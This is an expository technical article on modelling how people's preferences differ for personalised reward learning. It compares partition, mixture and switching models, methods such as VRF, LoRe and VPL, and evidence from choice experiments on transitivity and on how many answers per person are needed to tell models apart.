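For Ruth at 53% Brief, the types' leads for medium over long are 3 and −1, so μ = 1.12 and s² ≈ 4. Accounting for s² lowers the probability that she picks medium from 0.75 to 0.67. Lee and colleagues describe this adjustment as allowing for uncertainty in the reward, and report that it improved accuracy on all three of their datasets. But the adjustment treats Ruth's weights as membership probabilities, since s² is the variance her lead would have if she belonged wholly to one type and the weights were the chances of each. Someone known from three thousand answers to be 53% Brief would get the same reduction.

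VRF handles new users quickly because a trained network computes their weights without any fitting. Once the language model has processed a person's comparisons, this step takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient descent, including PAL and LoRe. For a million users, the step would take about 10 minutes with VRF and 23 to 32 hours with the other methods.

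### Producing responses for a blended person

A reward function for each person is of little use if the developer can't produce responses that score well on it. Training a separate language model for every possible weight vector is impossible, because there are infinitely many. But K models may be enough. Suppose a developer trains one policy per type, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the original model π₀. By a standard result, the best policy for reward r_k gives response y a probability proportional to

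π₀(y) exp(r_k(y)/β)

Multiplying the K policies together, each raised to the power of its weight, gives the best policy for the blended reward, up to normalization. Because the weights add up to one, the product is proportional to π₀(y) exp(Σ w_k r_k(y)/β).

In the length example, if the original model writes short, medium and long responses equally often and β = 1, Brief's policy and Thorough's policy each write a medium response 27% of the time. The even blend writes one 58% of the time, as it should for someone who likes medium best. Switching at random between the two policies would still produce a medium response only 27% of the time.

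Nobody can multiply probabilities over every possible response, so practical methods approximate the ideal blend. Ramé and colleagues' *Rewarded Soups* (2023) trained a model on each reward separately, then averaged the models' parameters using the desired weights. This average is not guaranteed to produce the ideal blend, so it has to be tested by experiment. A 2024 method by Shi and colleagues combines objectives while generating the text. Bose and colleagues cite both, among other later methods, as evidence that K models can serve any weight vector, but add that these methods take the rewards and weights as given. LoRe could supply both the rewards and the weights, although its main experiments test predictions of people's choices, not the responses of combined models.

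Interpolation reduces training but doesn't solve the validation problem. *Reranking* comes closer to solving it. One ordinary language model writes several candidate responses, the person's blended reward scores them, and she sees the highest-scoring one. The developer has only one language model to validate, and that model could have given any of the responses to anybody. He still has to check what the rewards select, since a badly fitted one could keep picking the worst candidate. Reranking also multiplies the computation needed for each response, and it can't help if none of the candidates suits the person.

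Lee and colleagues tested reranking on PRISM participants whose data they had not used in training. VRF raised the win rate more than any rival method, even for people with only three to five comparisons. Results like these need some caution because the original participants aren't available to judge the new responses. Bose and colleagues warn that researchers usually rely on automated judges instead, which tend to favour majority tastes. A judge with that bias is least reliable for people with unusual preferences, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

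### People beyond the extremes

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that once the types are fixed, their model, PAL, can't represent a new user who falls outside the convex hull of those types. They suggest learning new types as such users arrive, but leave that to future work.

If a person's ideal point is +2, the closest blend of Brief and Thorough is 100% Thorough, which has an ideal point of +1. This mismatch matters little when she chooses between a medium and a long response, since she picks the long one 95% of the time and the model predicts 73%. But when she chooses between a long response at +1 and a very long one at +2, she picks the very long one 73% of the time and the model predicts 27%. More answers from her won't change that prediction, because her weight on Thorough is already 100%.

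## The case for dropping both restrictions

One number is enough to describe the person whose ideal point is +2. Apart from a term that cancels in comparisons, her reward for a response of length x is −x² + cx, where c is twice her ideal point. Only c differs between people. Brief has c = −2, Thorough has c = 2, and someone who likes medium responses best has c = 0. A partition model allows only −2 and 2, and a mixture model allows any value from −2 to 2, so neither can represent the person at +2, who has c = 4.

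Some researchers therefore put no limits on such coefficients. But the limits help prevent extreme estimates. Suppose someone compares a very long response with a long one three times and picks the very long one every time. The very long response leads by c − 3 points, so raising c always makes these choices more probable, and the best-fitting c is infinite. A mixture model caps c at 2. An unrestricted model needs another way to limit c, usually a penalty on large coefficients, and the analyst has to choose its strength.

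### Weights that can be negative

If LoRe has only one type, with direction v, the simplex constraint gives everyone a weight of 1 and therefore the same reward function. Allowing any non-negative weight hardly helps, because people can then care more or less about what v measures, but nobody can dislike what another person likes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) lets weights take either sign, so one direction can represent both people who like something and people who dislike it.

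A mixture model can get the same effect as signed weights by using two opposed types, v and −v. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has the reward direction 0.8v − 0.2v = 0.6v. Eldagla and colleagues point out that signed weights on v produce exactly the same reward functions as non-negative weights on v and −v. The two versions predicted equally well in their artificial test. On two real datasets, however, personal weights did not measurably improve on a direction shared by everyone. If the weights must also add up to one, the opposed types can only produce reward directions from −v to v, but a long enough v covers any given population.

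Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, use opposed types to personalise simulated robots and vehicles. They take the difference between the preferred and the rejected movement in each comparison and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. The analysis can't distinguish a direction from its opposite, so they keep both. A new user then makes a few comparisons, and each direction gets a weight proportional to

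exp(average log-probability of her answers under that direction)

The weights are positive and add up to one, so this is a mixture model. If a direction and its opposite fit a person equally well, they cancel out.

A weakness of this method is that people's choices have little influence on the directions it finds. Reversing a choice reverses the sign of the difference, which affects the analysis only by changing the average that the method subtracts. The directions may therefore reflect how the movements differ, whether or not people disagree about them.

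### Why the directions lose their meaning

Suppose responses vary in length L and formality F, and someone's reward is 2L + F. One analyst describes her reward using the directions L and F, with weights 2 and 1. Another uses L + F and L − F, with weights 1.5 and 0.5. Since 1.5(L + F) + 0.5(L − F) = 2L + F, the two descriptions predict the same choices, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

The same holds for any number of directions. Put K directions into the columns of a matrix V. For any invertible K × K matrix R,

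Vw = (VR)(R⁻¹w)

so the analyst can replace the directions with VR and everyone's weights with R⁻¹w without changing a single prediction. Eldagla and colleagues show that their penalties don't change either. By choosing R, an analyst can give a direction any degree of similarity to a concept such as politeness, so there is no point in asking what the third direction stands for. The simplex allows much less freedom, because everyone's new weights must still be non-negative and add up to one.

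Each person's overall direction, Vw, doesn't depend on R. Eldagla and colleagues split w into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation, then interpret only the population's direction and each person's direction. Where they need separate axes, they take the main axes along which people deviate from the population, then apply *varimax*, a standard rotation meant to make axes easier to read. The resulting choice of axes is only a convention, since any other set would give the same predictions.

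A model that allows negative weights can do better than both the partition and mixture models when people's preferences are more extreme than the group profiles, or when people take opposite sides on several matters at once. Learning the weights requires knowing which answers came from the same person, but not who that person is.

### Learned features and learned user vectors

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write a person's reward as

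r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

where a neural network shared by everyone computes the *reward features* φ and the personal coefficients w can be any real numbers. This is LoRe's reward function without the simplex, and the model learns its features and fits new users in the same way.

Barreto and colleagues' main test used artificial raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. That allows 2¹³ = 8,192 raters, and a partition model would need a type for each. A mixture model could represent all of them with 14 types, but the types would have to be far more extreme than the raters. In one such set, one type dislikes all 13 properties and each of the others likes a single property 25 times as strongly as any rater does. The reward-feature model, which had to learn its own features, predicted about 70% of new users' choices after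 ten answers from each. They also tried learning the features without distinguishing between raters and then fitting only the final layer to each new user. That did no better than a model with no personalisation, so the features have to be learned from data that records which rater gave each answer.

They also derive a bound on how far a model's error on the training data can be from its error in the whole population. With m raters who give n answers each, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the bound is

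√[(A/n + B) / m]

Here A is how much the loss varies between answers from the same person, and B is how much the average loss differs between people. More answers per rater reduce only A/n. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest with one answer from each of as many raters as possible. However, the bound describes how well a sample represents the population. One answer per rater isn't enough to estimate personal coefficients, so an analyst also needs enough answers from each rater to learn how raters differ.

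Barreto and colleagues expect the linear form to make the features' contributions easier to interpret. But the change-of-basis problem applies here too, because the network could return any invertible recombination of its features and the coefficients would adjust to match.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) also drops the linear form. Its method, variational preference learning (VPL), trains two networks together. An encoder takes several answers from one person and returns a normal distribution over a vector z that represents her. A decoder takes z and a response and returns a reward. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal. For a new user, the encoder computes z directly from her answers, without any further fitting.

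Because the decoder can be any function of z and the response, the model can represent a person who wants short recipes but detailed code, which fixed weights on a few shared types may not be able to express. However, fitting is no longer convex, and the coordinates of z have no evident meaning. Rewards can also end up on very different scales for different people, which makes it harder to train one policy for all of them. Poddar and colleagues address this by replacing each reward with the average probability that the response beats the others.

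Their tests don't show that describing people's preferences requires continuous vectors. One language test had two artificial users, one preferring the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. Using GPT-2, VPL correctly predicted 75% of choices and a single reward model 50%. With four artificial users, the figures were 61% and 53%. A partition model with two or four types would describe these populations perfectly.

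VPL can also stop using z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this *posterior collapse*. The text of the responses already helps the decoder predict many choices, and z is noisy early in training, so the decoder learns to ignore z and VPL becomes a single reward model. To detect collapse, they reverse all of a user's choices and run the encoder again. This should move z to the opposite side of zero, but a collapsed encoder returns the same z. On data with the same kind of artificial users as in Poddar's language tests, they found that the users had merged into one cluster. Their remedy adds a penalty during training when reversing the choices doesn't also reverse z.

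Kalra and colleagues also saw VPL collapse, in control tasks with large state spaces or long horizons. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, adopts the reversal penalty and then adjusts each user's vector to fit that user's answers. This restores some of the per-user fitting that the encoder was meant to avoid.

### Groups with variation inside them

Defenders of the partition model admit that people in a group are only similar, and an analyst can build that into the model. In a *hierarchical model* with groups, which choice modellers call a latent class model with random coefficients, each person's answers arise in three steps:

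1. She belongs to group k with probability π_k.
2. Her coefficients come from a normal distribution with the group's mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k.
3. She answers according to the Bradley–Terry model with those coefficients.

If the covariances are zero, this is the latent class model. With only one group, everyone varies around a single mean, much as in Eldagla's method, where the penalty on personal deviations serves the same purpose as the normal distribution.

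Suppose ideal points in the Thorough group have a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A member of the group compares a very long response with a long one four times and picks the very long one three times. Her most probable ideal point is then 1.5. If she keeps choosing in the same proportion, the estimate reaches 1.93 after 40 answers. The estimate starts at her group's mean and depends more on her own answers as they accumulate.

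Models like this resolve much of the dispute, because the analyst can estimate the spread within each group from the data instead of deciding in advance how sharply people divide. If two groups of equal size are centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, almost nobody is near 0 and a partition model is nearly right. If the standard deviation is 1 or more, the groups merge into a single hump that peaks at 0, and sorting people into Brief and Thorough describes the population badly.

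Some of the dispute remains. The model assumes that each group is normally distributed, so it can fit a single lopsided group as two normal ones. Finding two groups therefore doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. The model also can't represent someone who switches between types from one answer to the next, because it gives each person a single set of coefficients.

In principle, a model without either restriction beats both restricted models when people cluster but differ noticeably within clusters. It needs a lot of data, because with 13 coefficients, each group has 13 means and 91 variances and covariances to estimate. It also needs several answers per person, because differences between people are hard to tell from noise in their choices when each person gives only one answer.

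### Disagreement without identities

Many datasets don't record who gave which answer. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues work without this information by describing disagreement across the population instead of each individual's preferences. They learn several reward functions with shares α_j that add up to one. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total share of the functions that score A above B equals the fraction of annotators who prefer A. They measure the error as the average squared difference between that total share and that fraction.

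A small set of reward functions can come close to perfect calibration. If an analyst could draw k people at random and use their true reward functions with equal shares, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, that limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about ten percentage points. In practice nobody observes the true functions, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard). Instead, they add one reward model at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones.

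On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to match the annotators' split better than any single reward function that always picks the majority's choice. That baseline is weak, because a single Bradley–Terry model also gives probabilities, which could match the split without representing any of the competing views.

A calibrated model doesn't necessarily show who holds which preferences. Suppose half the annotators rank responses short, medium, long and the other half rank them in the reverse order. Every pair splits evenly. The pairs also split evenly if half rank them medium, short, long and the other half long, short, medium, but now medium is the favourite of half the annotators instead of none. The fractions are also the same whether 30% of the population is Brief or everybody answers as Brief 30% of the time. Without annotator identities, the data therefore can't show whether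 a partition or a switching model is right.

Halpern and colleagues argue that this suits human preferences because they are fluid and depend on context. Their approach works better than both restricted models when people have no stable type or weights, or when the aim is to reflect a population's range of views. A developer can show a user one answer from each policy, let her choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the shares. The method needs several annotators for each pair of responses (the four datasets average between 3.5 and 10), whereas the personal models need several answers from each annotator.

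A model trained on anonymous data can still be personalised later. Kalra and colleagues can learn their directions without knowing who made each comparison. They need to know who is answering only when a new user makes a few comparisons of her own.

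## What is averaged when a person is a blend

Someone who is half Brief and half Thorough has to choose between a medium response and a long one. Her weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but the probability that she picks medium depends on how the model uses them:

- *Averaging ideal points* puts hers at 0, so she wants medium-length responses. Medium leads long by one point, and she picks it with probability 0.73.
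- *Switching* makes her answer as Brief half the time, picking medium with probability 0.95, and as Thorough the other half, picking it with probability 0.27. Overall the probability is 0.61.
- *Averaging linear rewards* assumes that Brief always wants less length (reward −2x) and Thorough always wants more (reward 2x). The two cancel, every response gets a reward of zero, and she picks medium with probability 0.50, as if she didn't care about length.

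The linear types are the usual Brief and Thorough without the −x² in their rewards. That term is the same for short and long responses, so dropping it doesn't affect choices between them, and Brief still picks short 98% of the time. An analyst who had only asked about short and long responses could not tell which version was right, so she would not know whether an evenly blended person likes medium responses best or is indifferent to length.

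With uneven weights, the models can disagree about a person's favourite. For someone who is 70% Brief, they give these probabilities:

| Choice | Averaged ideal points | Switching | Averaged linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium over short | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| medium over long | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| short over long | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

She likes medium best if the model averages ideal points, and short best under the other two kinds of averaging. In methods such as LoRe, whose rewards are linear in the embedding, a blend of opposed types can give medium length the highest reward only if the embedding already contains something like closeness to medium length.

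### When rewards and ideal points give the same average

For the original Brief and Thorough, averaging rewards makes the same predictions as averaging ideal points. Write p̄ = Σ w_k p_k for the average ideal point. Multiplying out the squares, and using the fact that the weights add up to one, gives

−Σ w_k ‖x − p_k‖² = −‖x − p̄‖² − Σ w_k ‖p_k − p̄‖²

The last sum doesn't depend on the response x, so it cancels in every comparison. For the even blend, the average reward is −1 for medium and −2 for long. An ideal point at 0 gives medium 0 and long −1, so medium leads by one point in both cases.

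The cancelled term still matters to a developer who compares satisfaction between people, for instance under the max-min rule. The evenly blended person's reward never exceeds −1 if rewards are averaged, whereas a medium response satisfies her completely if ideal points are averaged. Both models predict the same choices, so the developer can't tell from her choices which is right.

The equality holds only if all types measure distance the same way. Suppose Brief cares three times as much about length, with reward −3(x + 1)², while Thorough keeps −(x − 1)². The average reward now peaks at −0.5, and the even blend is indifferent between short and medium. Averaging the ideal points would still put her ideal point at 0. The equality also depends on squaring the distance. If each type's reward is instead minus the distance to its ideal point, the average reward is −1 everywhere between the two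 ideal points, and the blend is indifferent among all three responses.

It can also fail when the question is not a choice between two options. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, discuss survey statements such as "I am fine with the current level of enforcement of U.S. immigration laws." People who want stricter enforcement and people who want less both disagree. Suppose each of these types agrees with probability 0.1. Someone who switches between them also agrees with probability 0.1. Someone whose ideal point lies halfway between them is a moderate and will probably agree.

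Duck-Mayr and Montgomery point out that this doesn't happen when people with quadratic preferences choose between two options. In the length example, a person with ideal point a gives medium a lead of 1 − 2a over long. This lead is linear in a, so averaging the leads gives the same result as averaging the ideal points. Their model lets agreement peak at a point on the axis and fall on both sides. They apply it to survey answers and to votes in the US Supreme Court and Congress, where members at opposite extremes sometimes reject the same moderate bill.

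### How strongly each type feels

How strongly each type prefers one option to another affects a person's choices if she averages the types' rewards, but has little effect if she switches between types. Suppose one type favours A over B by 4 points and another favours B by 1. In an even blend, averaging gives A a lead of 1.5, so she picks A with probability 0.82. If she switches, she picks A with probability 0.98 half the time and 0.27 the other half, or 0.63 overall.

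If the first type favoured A by 40 points instead of 4, she would be virtually certain to pick A under averaged rewards. If she switched between types, her probability of picking A would stay at 0.63, because the type in favour can contribute at most half of the answers. A type that opposes A picks it less than half the time, so a switching person with weight w on the types in favour picks A with probability below w + (1 − w)/2, which is 0.75 for an even split.

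The two approaches can even differ on which option is more likely to be chosen. If the type that favours A by 4 has a weight of only 0.25, the probability of choosing A is 0.56 with averaged rewards and 0.45 with switching.

Comparisons alone don't show whose feeling is stronger, so they don't justify averaging rewards on the grounds that the stronger feeling should win. A Bradley–Terry model infers a lead of 4 because people of that type pick A 98% of the time. They may feel strongly, or the difference may simply be easy for them to see. Averaging rewards treats their consistency as strength of feeling in either case.

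Variational Reward Factorization falls between averaging and switching. For Ruth, at 53% Brief, it gave medium over long a probability of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for plain averaging and 0.63 for switching with the same weights. The model starts by averaging rewards, then adjusts for disagreement between the types. This adjustment approximates the average of the types' choice probabilities, so the model's predictions are fairly close to those of a switching model.

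### Drawing a type for every answer

Switching models for comparisons borrow their structure from *topic models*, which treat each document as a blend of topics and draw each word from one of them. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *A Topic Modeling Approach to Ranking*, replace documents with people, words with comparisons and topics with K rankings of all the items. Their motive is that several factors, such as price and brand, can influence the same shopper to different degrees. The model produces each person's answers as follows:

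1. Draw her weight vector from the population's distribution of weights.
2. For each comparison, draw a pair of items at random.
3. Draw one of the K rankings, using her weights as the probabilities.
4. Record a choice of whichever item that ranking puts higher.

Steps 2 to 4 start afresh for every comparison. A latent class model would draw the ranking once per person and keep it. For any given pair, the probability that she picks item i over item j is

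P(i over j) = total weight of the rankings that place i above j

The rankings contain no noise, so if all K of them put one response above another, everyone always chooses the higher one. Rankings also don't record how much better one response is than another. Brief ranks the responses short, medium, long, and Thorough ranks them in reverse. Someone who is 70% Brief therefore picks short over long with probability 0.7, and medium over long with the same probability.

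Ding and colleagues add noise in their Mixed Membership Mallows Model, in which each type is a probability distribution over rankings. Colin Mallows introduced this distribution in 1957. It has a reference ranking σ_k and a dispersion φ_k between 0 and 1, and gives each ranking σ the probability

P(σ) = φ_k^d(σ, σ_k) / Z_k

Here d(σ, σ_k) is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of items that the two rankings order differently, and Z_k makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the reference ranking has any probability when φ = 0, and all rankings are equally likely when φ = 1.

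With Brief's ranking of short, medium, long as the reference and φ = 0.5, the reference gets a relative weight of 1. The two rankings that reverse one pair get 0.5 each, the two that reverse two pairs get 0.25 each, and the complete reversal gets 0.125. The weights add up to 2.625, so the reference ranking has a probability of 0.38. Brief picks short over medium and medium over long with probability 0.67 each, and short over long with probability 0.76, since items further apart in the reference ranking change places less often.

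The generative steps are the same as before, except that after drawing a type for a comparison, the model draws a new full ranking from that type's Mallows distribution and uses it to answer. Someone who is 70% Brief now picks short over long with probability 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.24 ≈ 0.60. She can contradict herself because her type changes between comparisons or because two rankings drawn from the same type differ. As every φ shrinks to zero, the model becomes the earlier one with fixed rankings. Ding and colleagues report that the model's predictions of real preferences are competitive with those of existing methods.

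### Multiplying the types together

Heller's model, which spread people between clusters by means of a single parameter, doesn't draw a type for each answer. Heller and colleagues multiply the types' probability distributions together, each raised to the power of the person's weight, and rescale the result:

P(answer) ∝ P₁(answer)^w₁ × … × P_K(answer)^w_K

This is called *partial membership*, and it is the same operation as multiplying policies to serve a blended user. For a two-way choice, it averages the types' *log-odds*, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Gruhl and Erosheva (2014), in *A Tale of Two (Types of) Memberships*, contrast this with switching, which averages the probabilities themselves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in reward between the two options, so partial membership with Bradley–Terry types is the same as averaging rewards.

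If two types say yes with probabilities 0.1 and 0.8, an even blend says yes with probability 0.45 under switching and 0.40 under partial membership. If the lower probability is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the blend's probabilities fall to 0.40 and 0.06. If it is exactly zero, switching still gives 0.40, but partial membership gives zero. Gruhl and Erosheva observe that under partial membership, any weight on a type that never says yes has this effect. An analyst who averages rewards should therefore watch for types with exaggerated reward differences between options, because they can dominate the predictions for people who have little weight on them.

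Heller and colleagues applied a partial membership model with two types to the votes of 99 US senators on 633 questions in 2001 and 2002. Most senators were close to one type or the other, and about 20% lay in between. On every vote, an in-between senator's log-odds of voting yes lie between those of the two types. If one type votes yes with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.4, an evenly placed senator votes yes with probability 0.89. If she instead switched between the types, voting as a Democrat half the time and as a Republican the other half, the probability would be 0.70.

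The contrast is easier to see when answers are numbers, such as ratings. Gruhl and Erosheva simulated people with two numerical outcomes and three types, each with its own average on both outcomes. Under switching, each person drew a type separately for each outcome, so the data formed up to nine clusters, one for each combination of types. Under partial membership, a person's own averages could lie anywhere between those of the types, and the data formed a cloud.

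For real data, they studied the playing styles of 332 basketball players and chose partial membership, partly because their variables were season averages. They suggest that switching would suit records of individual actions better, since a player might act as one type on one occasion and another on the next. By the same reasoning, switching probably suits a person's individual clicks better than her average rating of each product. But individual clicks may also come from one stable blended preference with some noise, so the form of the data isn't enough to choose between the models.

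### Choices that go round in circles

A person whose rewards are averages has one reward for each option. In the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the option with the higher reward more than half the time. Her majority choices over many repetitions are therefore always *transitive*: if she usually picks A over B and B over C, then A has a higher reward than C, so she usually picks A over C.

With switching this need not be so. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate it with an academic who meets a student three days a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching. Her rankings of an alumni centre (A), a business library (B) and a coffee shop (C) are:

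| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

Over many meetings she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although every ranking she uses is transitive. The same thing happens when three voters with these rankings decide by majority, a paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. (Two fixed rankings can't produce such a cycle, because the one with more weight wins every pair on which they differ.)

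Averaged rewards can't reproduce her choices. If she gives her first choice 2 points, her second 1 and her last 0, each place averages one point over the three days, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. Other rewards wouldn't help either. In a Bradley–Terry model, someone who picks A over B two-thirds of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time must pick A over C 80% of the time, but she does so only 33% of the time.

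Switching still puts a limit on what people can do. Whenever a ranking places A above B and B above C, it also places A above C. The two conditions must hold together at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1 of the time, so

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

This is a *triangle inequality*. The academic only just satisfies it, with 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a colleague who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. His majority choices look consistent, but the sum is 1.1, which exceeds 1, so no set of changing classrooms could explain his choices.

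Bradley–Terry choices also obey the triangle inequalities, because one can produce them by adding random noise to each option's reward and picking the option with the higher total. A violated triangle inequality is therefore evidence against both averaged rewards and switching, while a cycle in majority choices is evidence only against averaged rewards.

### Whether people's choices break these rules

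In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment that seemed to show people with cyclical preferences. He offered pairs of gambles in which the bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. After a preliminary test on 18 students, he kept the eight who seemed most likely to produce cycles and had each of them choose 20 times between every pair from a set of five gambles. He concluded that five of the eight had significantly intransitive majority choices.

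Regenwetter and colleagues replied that switching between transitive rankings could have produced those cycles. They tested a model in which a person draws rankings of the five gambles from any probability distribution over the 120 possible rankings. For five options, the model's only restrictions on choice probabilities are the triangle inequalities. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one inequality, but chance could readily explain the violations for all but one of them.

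They then ran a new experiment with 18 students and no preliminary selection. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for each pair of gambles in three sets of five. Other gambles came in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. One set updated Tversky's prizes, another had cash gambles with equal expected winnings, and the third offered goods such as film rentals and sandwiches. Only one student significantly broke the triangle inequalities, and only in the two cash sets. To check that the test could detect violations, the researchers simulated choices from 1,000 random sets of probabilities that broke the inequalities, and the test detected 77% of these sets.

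The model allows so many distributions over rankings that it includes the Bradley–Terry model, the Mallows models and a person who tosses a coin for every choice. Its good fit therefore doesn't show that the students were switching between a few types. In one student's answers to the gambles with equal expected winnings, 49 of 200 triples were cyclical, about as many as coin tossing would produce, yet the model fitted the answers perfectly.

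Later analyses were less favourable to transitivity. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews calculations that compare each rule with a model that allows any choice probabilities. Of Tversky's eight participants, six gave strong evidence against transitive majority choices, but only three gave strong evidence against the triangle inequalities. At least three people therefore gave strong evidence against averaged rewards but not against switching. Tversky had selected the participants for their cycles, so these results can't show how common this is. In four later studies with similar gambles, just over a fifth of participants gave strong evidence against transitive majority choices. About a quarter gave strong evidence against the triangle inequalities, and so fit neither way of blending.

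One explanation is that some people compare gambles feature by feature without giving each gamble an overall value. Tversky proposed that they choose the bigger prize when the chances of winning differ only slightly, and the better chance when the difference is large. Someone who does this may prefer each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize, yet prefer the gamble with the smallest prize to the one with the largest. Ranyard and colleagues compared this rule with one that weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. For two-thirds of the participants for whom they could make predictions, one of these two rules predicted cycles in majority choices and fitted well, better than the alternatives. A person who consistently follows such a rule has no fixed ranking to average or switch to.

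## When answers can tell the two models apart

A partition and a mixture can predict exactly the same answers from a population, in which case collecting more answers of the same kind won't help an analyst choose between them. How soon their predictions differ depends mainly on how many answers each person gives. In the following example, members of three populations answer questions with two options, A and B. Each person has a probability p of picking A, which is the same on every question.

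- In the *Split* population, half the people have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. This is a partition with two types.
- In the *Coin-toss* population, everybody has p = 0.5.
- In the *Spread* population, p varies continuously, following a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.281. Most people are close to 0 or 1, but about 22% lie between 0.25 and 0.75. This is a switching model with two types, one who always picks A and one who never does, and p is a person's weight on the type who always does.

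| Outcome | Split | Coin-toss | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| one answer, A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| two answers, both A | 0.410 | 0.250 | 0.410 |
| three answers, all A | 0.365 | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| four answers, all A | 0.328 | 0.063 | 0.336 |
| four answers, two of each | 0.049 | 0.375 | 0.097 |

With one answer from each person, an analyst can estimate only the average of p, which is 0.5 in both Split and Coin-toss. With two answers, the chance of A both times is the average of p², which is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41 in Split and 0.25 in Coin-toss. A person's two answers agree 82% of the time in Split and 50% in Coin-toss. An analyst who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs only about 17 people.

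Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, derive a general measure from this. In Split, two different people disagree 50% of the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 18% of the time. The 32-point gap measures how much people differ in a lasting way, and it requires no model of their rewards. In Coin-toss the gap is zero, which could mean that people have weak preferences, or that they have none and pick at random because the form forces a choice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions can't separate these explanations, but that an option to abstain can. Repeated questions can also mislead, because someone who remembers her first answer and gives it again will seem more decided than she is.

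Telling Split from Spread takes four answers. For a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to a, the average of p² is (a + 1)/(2(2a + 1)), which equals 0.41 when a = 0.28125. Multiplying by (a + 2)/(2a + 2) gives the average of p³, 0.365. Both averages match Split's, and the second match follows from the first because both populations are symmetric around 0.5. Multiplying by (a + 3)/(2a + 3) gives an average p⁴ of 0.336, whereas Split's is (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴)/2 = 0.328.

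With the same error rates as before, an analyst who counted only the people answering A four times would need a sample of about 27,000 people to detect this difference. If she instead counted people who gave two answers of each kind, she would need about 190, because such people are twice as common in Spread, which has people in the middle.

### How types imitate a blend

The same pattern holds for any number of types. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) explains that with t answers from each of many people, an analyst can estimate the averages of p, p², …, pᵗ, but not of higher powers. A partition with K types has K probabilities and K − 1 free shares, so it can match 2K − 1 of these averages. Two types can therefore match any spread of p when each person gives three answers. Conversely, *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022)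 proves that K types can be identified from N answers per person if 2K ≤ N + 1. Three answers are enough to find two types, assuming there are two, and a fourth is needed to check that assumption. *Least squares moment identification of binary regression mixtures models* (2018) also finds that three answers are enough, under further conditions, when people's choices depend on measured features of the options.

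If the check fails, a defender of the partition can add a type. Suppose 38% of people have p = 0.96, 38% have p = 0.04 and 24% have p = 0.5. With four or five answers per person, this partition matches Spread, apart from rounding in the two extreme probabilities. With six, the populations differ, but so little that even a test using all the counts needs about 2,600 people to tell them apart. In general, a partition can match any continuous spread exactly with about half as many types as there are answers per person. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that with t answers per person, the best guaranteed error in the estimated distribution of p is of order 1/t, however large the population.

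An analyst can also rewrite a switching model as a partition when the questions differ, as in the earlier example with 1,024 classes. Statisticians once disagreed about which model contained the other. Erosheva, Fienberg and Joutard recount in *Describing disability through individual-level mixture models for multivariate binary data* (2007) that Manton, Woodbury and Tolley described the latent class model as a special case of the switching model in 1994. Shelby Haberman argued the reverse in a 1995 review. Both claims were correct because Haberman allowed the latent class model to have more classes.

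The proof only multiplies out brackets. Given her weights w, a person's chance of a set of answers is a product over questions, and each factor is a sum over types:

Πⱼ Σₖ wₖ P(answer j | type k)

Multiplying this out gives a sum with one term per class. Each class's share of the population is the product of the weights it uses, averaged over people. For Spread with two questions, the class that answers both as the type who always picks A has a share of 0.41, which is the average of p². The class that answers both as the type who never picks A also has a share of 0.41. The two classes that answer one question as each type have shares of 0.09 each.

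With 16 yes/no questions, as in the survey of elderly Americans' daily activities that Erosheva and colleagues analyse, two profiles produce 2¹⁶ = 65,536 classes. Classes that use each profile for the same number of questions must have equal shares of the population, and 16 averages of the weights determine all 65,536 shares. These constraints distinguish a blended population from an arbitrary collection of classes, and an analyst can test them only with enough answers per person.

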